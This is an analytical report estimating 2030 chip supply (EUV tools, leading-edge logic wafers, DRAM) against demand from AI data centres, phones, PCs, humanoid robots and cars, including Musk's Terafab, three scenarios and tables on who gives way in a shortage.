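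Musk's record on schedules is poor, and not only for robotaxis. In 2020 he promised 10 gigawatt-hours of Tesla's new battery cell within a year, and Notebookcheck puts output at about 2% of the original goal. The battery is a fairer comparison for Terafab than the robotaxi, because Tesla was also trying to bring a difficult manufacturing process in-house. Equipment suppliers now treat Terafab as a serious customer, but suppliers and analysts doubt both the schedule and the demand, according to *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* (Hsiao, 2026).

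### Whether Terafab would add to the world's chips

Terafab needs tools from the same suppliers as other chipmakers. On SpaceX's October call, an analyst asked Musk whether the company had ordered EUV machines. He didn't answer directly, but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries. The Terafab team is willing to pay extra for speed, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk wants to move at 'light speed' on the Terafab project*.

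ASML has said it can't fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. If it can't make more tools, each one that goes to Terafab means one fewer for TSMC, Samsung or a memory maker. Using Patel's cautious figure for its speed, one EUV tool can process about 30,000 N3 wafers a year, enough for 3 million working Thor-sized chips at a yield of 70%, or about 1.5 million at 34%. Terafab could therefore lower the world's chip output in its first years while raising Musk's share of it.

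Terafab would add to output if cleanroom space were the limit, because it would give tools a place to run. But if EUV tools become the main limit in 2028 or 2029, as Patel expects, Terafab would open just as new cleanrooms became less valuable. Memory is a partial exception, since a DRAM wafer needs far fewer EUV passes than a logic wafer, so each tool can process many more DRAM wafers.

Terafab could also lead ASML and its suppliers to expand. A firm order for 180 tools, well over ASML's planned output for 2028, might convince suppliers who still doubt the forecasts of AI demand, though informal talk of a million wafers after 2032 probably won't. Mirror makers would need to start expanding soon to affect supply in 2030, and they would want deposits first.

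Without such an order, a forecast based on ASML's planned output already includes any EUV tools that Terafab receives, so adding Terafab's own production targets would count the same tools twice.

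## All four uses in one budget for 2030

A budget for all four uses has to count each tool, wafer and gigabyte only once. The total already includes Terafab's tools, because ASML's finance chief said in July that the company's expansion plans allow for them (Euronext, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*).

This budget is an original calculation, not a published forecast. It compares the leading-edge logic wafers, DRAM and EUV passes that data centres, devices, robots and cars would need in 2030 with what factories could supply. On moderate assumptions, supply just covers demand. If data centres keep growing at their recent pace, demand exceeds supply, and robots and cars contribute very little to the shortage.

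### What factories could supply

Under ASML's current plans, chipmakers would have about 645 EUV tools at the start of 2030. At Patel's figure of 590,000 passes per tool, they could make about 380 million passes a year.

TSMC's plans are the best guide to the supply of logic wafers. 정 (2026), in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, reports that TSMC's 3 nm capacity should grow from 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 210,000 in mid-2027. Its 2 nm capacity should be 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. If that grows by 70% a year, as TSMC expects, it will reach about 260,000 by the end of 2028. If TSMC also converts a third of its 5 nm lines and keeps 90% of the market, the world would make about 8 million leading-edge wafers a year at the end of 2028, and close to 10 million after one more year of similar growth. These estimates could be too high, because the 2 nm growth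 that 정 reports for the first half of 2027 is equivalent to only about 50% a year.

DRAM is harder to forecast. Each gigabyte of HBM counts as three to four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM in this budget, because it uses three to four times as much wafer area. Counted this way, the 2026 supply of 50 exabytes is equivalent to about 60. Growth of 16% a year, the rate implied by Morgan Stanley's figure for 2027, would bring that to about 110 exabytes in 2030.

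| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| EUV tools at the start of 2030 | 645 | Tom's Hardware, on ASML's plans; output flat after 2028 |
| Passes per tool | 590,000 a year | Patel |
| Passes per wafer | 20 for logic, 4.8 for DRAM | Patel; DRAM figure implied by Patel's totals |
| Logic supply | 10 million wafers | 정 and Focus Taiwan, extended to 2030 |
| DRAM supply | 110 exabytes | Chiam and colleagues for 2026; growth from Morgan Stanley |
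| One gigawatt of data centres | 61,000 logic wafers, 0.68 exabytes | Patel, at about 4,000 GB per DRAM wafer |
| One million robots | 10,000 logic wafers, 0.128 exabytes | Chiam and colleagues |
| One million cars, one large chip each | 10,000 logic wafers, 0.064 exabytes | Thor-sized chip; memory from Counterpoint Research |
| Phones | 1 billion, with 100 mm² chips and 12 GB | Number from IDC's 2027 forecast, rounded up; specifications assumed |
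| PCs | 230 million, with 200 mm² chips and 16 GB | Number from IDC's 2027 forecast; specifications assumed |
| Ordinary servers and other products | 0.8 million logic wafers, 30 exabytes | What remains of 2025 logic output (Epoch AI) and 2026 DRAM output, held flat |

The last row is the least certain, and it is large because servers need so much memory. TrendForce quotes an executive at the memory maker Nanya as saying that HBM and server DRAM already make up more than half of DRAM demand and will pass 60%. If ordinary servers need more memory by 2030, less will be left for everything else.

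With the same inputs, estimated demand for 2026 roughly matches supply. If companies install 25 gigawatts of AI hardware this year, all uses together need about 170 million EUV passes, and the 250 to 300 tools that existed early in the year can make 148 to 177 million. The match suggests that Patel's low figure for tool speed is about right, though two errors could be cancelling out.

### Three scenarios

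The scenarios differ in how much data centres, robots and cars grow. Phones, PCs and other products stay the same.

**Current trends.** New data-centre capacity grows about 37% a year, from 25 gigawatts in 2026 to 90 in 2030. Fitzgerald expects the four largest cloud companies' spending to grow at that rate in 2027. Companies make half a million humanoid robots, as IDC forecasts, and a tenth of new cars have one large chip.

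**Fast data-centre growth.** Capacity grows 1.6-fold a year, as the number of AI chips sold has recently, and reaches 160 gigawatts. Companies make 3 million robots, and a quarter of new cars have a large chip.

**Mass adoption.** Data centres add 90 gigawatts, companies make 100 million robots, and half of all new cars are driverless, each with two large chips and 128 GB. This scenario is a stress test, since Denain and Rivière think that reaching even 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would take unusual luck. Extending the recent growth rate, which they distrust, gives 75 million in 2031.

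Each cell in the table gives millions of logic wafers, then exabytes of DRAM, then millions of EUV passes.

| Use | Current trends | Fast data-centre growth | Mass adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 5.5 / 61 / 180 | 9.8 / 109 / 320 | 5.5 / 61 / 180 |
| Phones and PCs | 2.6 / 16 / 71 | 2.6 / 16 / 71 | 2.6 / 16 / 71 |
| Other products | 0.8 / 30 / 52 | 0.8 / 30 / 52 | 0.8 / 30 / 52 |
| Humanoid robots | 0.005 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.03 / 0.4 / 1 | 1.0 / 13 / 35 |
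| Cars | 0.09 / 0.6 / 2.5 | 0.2 / 1.4 / 6 | 0.9 / 6 / 25 |
| **Total needed** | 9.0 / 108 / 306 | 13.4 / 157 / 450 | 10.8 / 126 / 363 |
| **Supply** | 10 / 110 / 380 | 10 / 110 / 380 | 10 / 110 / 380 |

If current trends continue, the four uses would take 98% of the DRAM, 90% of the logic wafers and 80% of the EUV passes in 2030. Memory is therefore the tightest input, although Patel expects EUV tools to be the main limit that year. The two results differ because Patel's ceiling assumes there will be enough factories to keep all the tools busy.

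In the fast-growth scenario, data centres would need 160 gigawatts, but there would be enough memory for only about 91 if every other use got its full share. Diverting all the DRAM from phones and PCs to data centres would raise that to only 115, so AI companies would bear most of the shortage.

They may well want that much. OpenAI is aiming for 52 gigawatts a year, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google probably each need the same, which would bring the total to 156. Patel called OpenAI's target reasonable because it was about a quarter of a 200-gigawatt supply, similar to the share of Blackwell GPUs that Patel expects OpenAI to have access to this year. The target would be 57% of a 91-gigawatt supply.

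Funding could run short before memory does. At $50 billion per gigawatt, adding even 90 gigawatts a year would cost $4.5 trillion annually, compared with the roughly $1 trillion that Patel estimates for the whole supply chain in 2026. Those 90 gigawatts would also be three times the world's AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which was 30 gigawatts according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If investors stopped increasing their spending in 2027, chip supply would easily cover all four uses, and memory makers would probably have too many factories.

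### How published forecasts compare

No published model seems to combine all four uses in physical units. PwC's *Semiconductor and beyond 2026* covers cars, servers and computing devices, but as markets for chips, without counting wafers. TechInsights' *Wafer Demand Forecast* (2025) counts wafers and projects that DRAM's share of the total, including wafers made with old processes, will rise from 16% to nearly 21% by 2030. If the total number of wafers didn't grow, DRAM wafers would increase by about 6% a year, and each wafer would have to hold about 10% more memory every year to reach the 16% annual growth assumed here.

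The closest match to a single budget for all four uses is a model from the research arm of Enverus, an energy-data company. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) reports the model's main results. It estimates that AI used 20–25% of all EUV passes in 2025 and forecasts that AI will use about 30% in 2030, when the industry will make 25 gigawatts of AI chips, with a range of 18 to 35. It gives no figures for robots, cars or phones.

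The 25-gigawatt and 90-gigawatt figures probably measure different things. The Enverus figure for 2023 is only 1.2 gigawatts, which is plausible for the chips' own power but low for whole data centres. Epoch AI finds that GPUs use about 40% of an AI data centre's power, so 25 gigawatts of chips would need data centres that draw over 60 gigawatts. By Patel's measure, which leaves out cooling and other losses, they would draw about 50.

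The remaining gap comes from the difference in AI's share of the tools. Thirty per cent of 380 million passes would be enough for 57 gigawatts, whereas the current-trends scenario gives data centres 47% of the passes. Enverus assumes that growth will come mainly from new tools, because other customers have already claimed the existing capacity. But Chiam and colleagues' forecast for TSMC's 3 nm lines, where AI is displacing phones and PCs, suggests that AI can also take existing capacity from other customers.

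AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 to support a scenario of very fast AI progress, is closer to the fast-growth case. It projected that AI chip production would grow 1.65-fold a year through 2027. Continuing at that rate from 25 gigawatts in 2026 would give 185 gigawatts in 2030, about twice what this budget's memory could support.

### When robots and cars start to displace data centres

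If chips are already short, even one robot displaces a little data-centre hardware. A more useful threshold is the number of robots that would displace a noticeable share of it.

Ten million Thor-class robots need 100,000 logic wafers and 1.28 exabytes of memory. That is enough logic for 1.6 gigawatts of data centres and enough memory for 1.9 gigawatts. Whether logic or memory is scarce, making about 5 million robots a year would therefore use 1% of a chip supply that could otherwise support 90 gigawatts of data centres, and making about 50 million would use 10%. Denain and Rivière consider 5 million a year plausible by the end of 2030, but 50 million is far more than they expect gear makers to support.

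Cars have less memory per chip, so the number needed to displace 1% of the supply depends more on whether logic or memory is short. If logic is short, it takes 5.5 million new cars a year with a large chip, or 6% of all new cars. If memory is short, it takes nearly 10 million. Displacing 10% would take 55 million cars a year if logic is short, and more than the world's entire car production if memory is short.

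A billion robots a year would far exceed the budget. Their logic chips alone would take every leading-edge wafer that factories could make in 2030, and nearly half the EUV passes that 700 tools could make. Their memory would take another 150 million passes and total 128 exabytes, more than the world's supply.

Other kinds of robot could add as much to chip demand as humanoids. If demand for robots surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière expect production of 8–15 million four-legged robots a year by the end of 2030, and consider 100–200 million drones achievable. Most drones now have far less computing power than a phone, but 150 million drones with a phone-sized chip each would need about 255,000 leading-edge wafers, the same number that 25 million humanoids would need.

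### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how much capacity data centres could add in the mass-adoption scenario if chipmakers supplied robots, cars and everyone else first. Data-centre demand in that scenario is 90 gigawatts.

| Change | Left for data centres | Input that sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 GW | DRAM |
| Robot chips are 800 mm² instead of 400 | 42 GW | Logic |
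| Robots have 32 GB instead of 128 | 77 GW | Logic |
| Seven robots share a data-centre GPU | 62 GW | DRAM |
| ASML makes only 65 tools a year from 2027 | 67 GW | DRAM and EUV |
| DRAM supply grows 10% a year instead of 16% | 34 GW | DRAM |
| Data centres need 50% more memory per gigawatt | 45 GW | DRAM |
| Companies make 10 million robots instead of 100 million | 84 GW | DRAM |

At 800 mm², a million robots need about 31,000 wafers instead of 10,000. Three million robots would need about 93,000, which is still less than 1% of world output.

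Offloading at seven robots per GPU makes the memory shortage slightly worse. Serving 100 million robots would take about 14 million B300s. Their HBM and ordinary memory would use as much wafer area as 16 exabytes of DRAM, compared with 13 if each robot had its own Thor. The 62 gigawatts left over do not include the GPUs serving the robots, which would need another 34 to 40 gigawatts of data centres. If later GPUs could each serve 14 robots with the same memory, offloading would need half as much memory and save about 5 exabytes compared with using Thors.

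Slower tool deliveries would have little effect at first. If ASML's output stayed at its 2026 level, there would be 535 tools by 2030 instead of 645, still just enough to make the memory and logic that data centres could get anyway. Every tool lost below that number would reduce chip output, but ASML would have to miss its plans badly for the total to fall below 535.

The budget includes a test with 50% more memory per gigawatt because two SemiAnalysis figures don't quite agree. Chiam and colleagues' estimates imply HBM demand of about 4.3 exabytes in 2026, enough for 43 gigawatts of Rubin GPUs, but Patel expects only 20 to 30 gigawatts of new hardware this year. Part of the gap arises because some of that HBM will go into accelerators that companies install in 2027, and because some chips carry more memory per watt than Rubin. But Patel's figure for memory per gigawatt may also be too low.

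Halving data-centre demand changes the result most. In the fast-growth scenario, cutting demand from 160 gigawatts to 80 would reduce the total DRAM needed to 102 exabytes and end the shortage. In the mass-adoption scenario, halving demand to 45 gigawatts would leave enough memory for over 100 million more robots. No plausible change to the number of robots or cars in 2030 has as large an effect.

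### Who gives way

In a shortage, the buyers who earn least from each wafer or gigabyte usually drop out first. The table divides the price of each finished product by the quantity of scarce parts it needs. The PC price is an assumption, and the robot price is the low end of McKinsey's range for the cost of its parts.

| Product | Sales per leading-edge logic wafer | Sales per GB of DRAM |
|---|---|---|
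| $150 phone with 4 GB | usually an older process | $38 |
| $1,000 PC with 16 GB | $260,000 | $63 |
| Data centre, at $50 billion per gigawatt | $820,000 | $74 |
| $1,000 phone with 12 GB | $590,000 | $83 |
| $30,000 robot with 128 GB | $3 million | $230 |
| $50,000 car with one large chip and 64 GB | $5 million | $780 |

The order fits what happened in 2026, when sales of cheap phones collapsed and carmakers mostly paid more and kept building. It also suggests why iPhone sales should hold up well, because an expensive phone earns about as much per gigabyte as a data centre.

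These sales also have to cover the rest of the product, so they overstate what a robot or car maker could bid. Memory's share of the price is a fairer comparison. At the $12 per gigabyte that Patel gave in March, DRAM makes up 32% of the price of the cheap phone, 16% of the data centre's, 5% of the robot's and 1.5% of the car's. If the price of memory doubled again, the cheap phone would become nearly impossible to sell, while the robot would cost about $1,500 more.

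However, chip designers don't receive those final prices. In 2025, Nvidia earned roughly $550,000 in computing revenue for each logic wafer that Epoch AI estimates it used. A wafer of Thor chips would bring in about $350,000, even at the developer kit's price. Nvidia will therefore favour data centres until robot makers offer more per chip.

Contracts also slow the process down. Patel says Nvidia, Amazon and Google pay TSMC in advance for new capacity, but he doesn't expect TSMC to drop Apple to make room for them. Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% more than it expected to need and cut back during the year. Patel thinks TSMC may stop supplying that extra 10%, so even a very large customer could lose its buffer before it loses any wafers it expected to need.

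If phone and PC sales were half the level in the budget, the DRAM saved would be enough for about 12 gigawatts of data centres. In the fast-growth scenario, data centres would still be more than 50 gigawatts short, so AI companies would mostly be bidding against one another. Work that earns the least per GPU, such as free chatbots and speculative research, would then have to wait or move to cheaper models.
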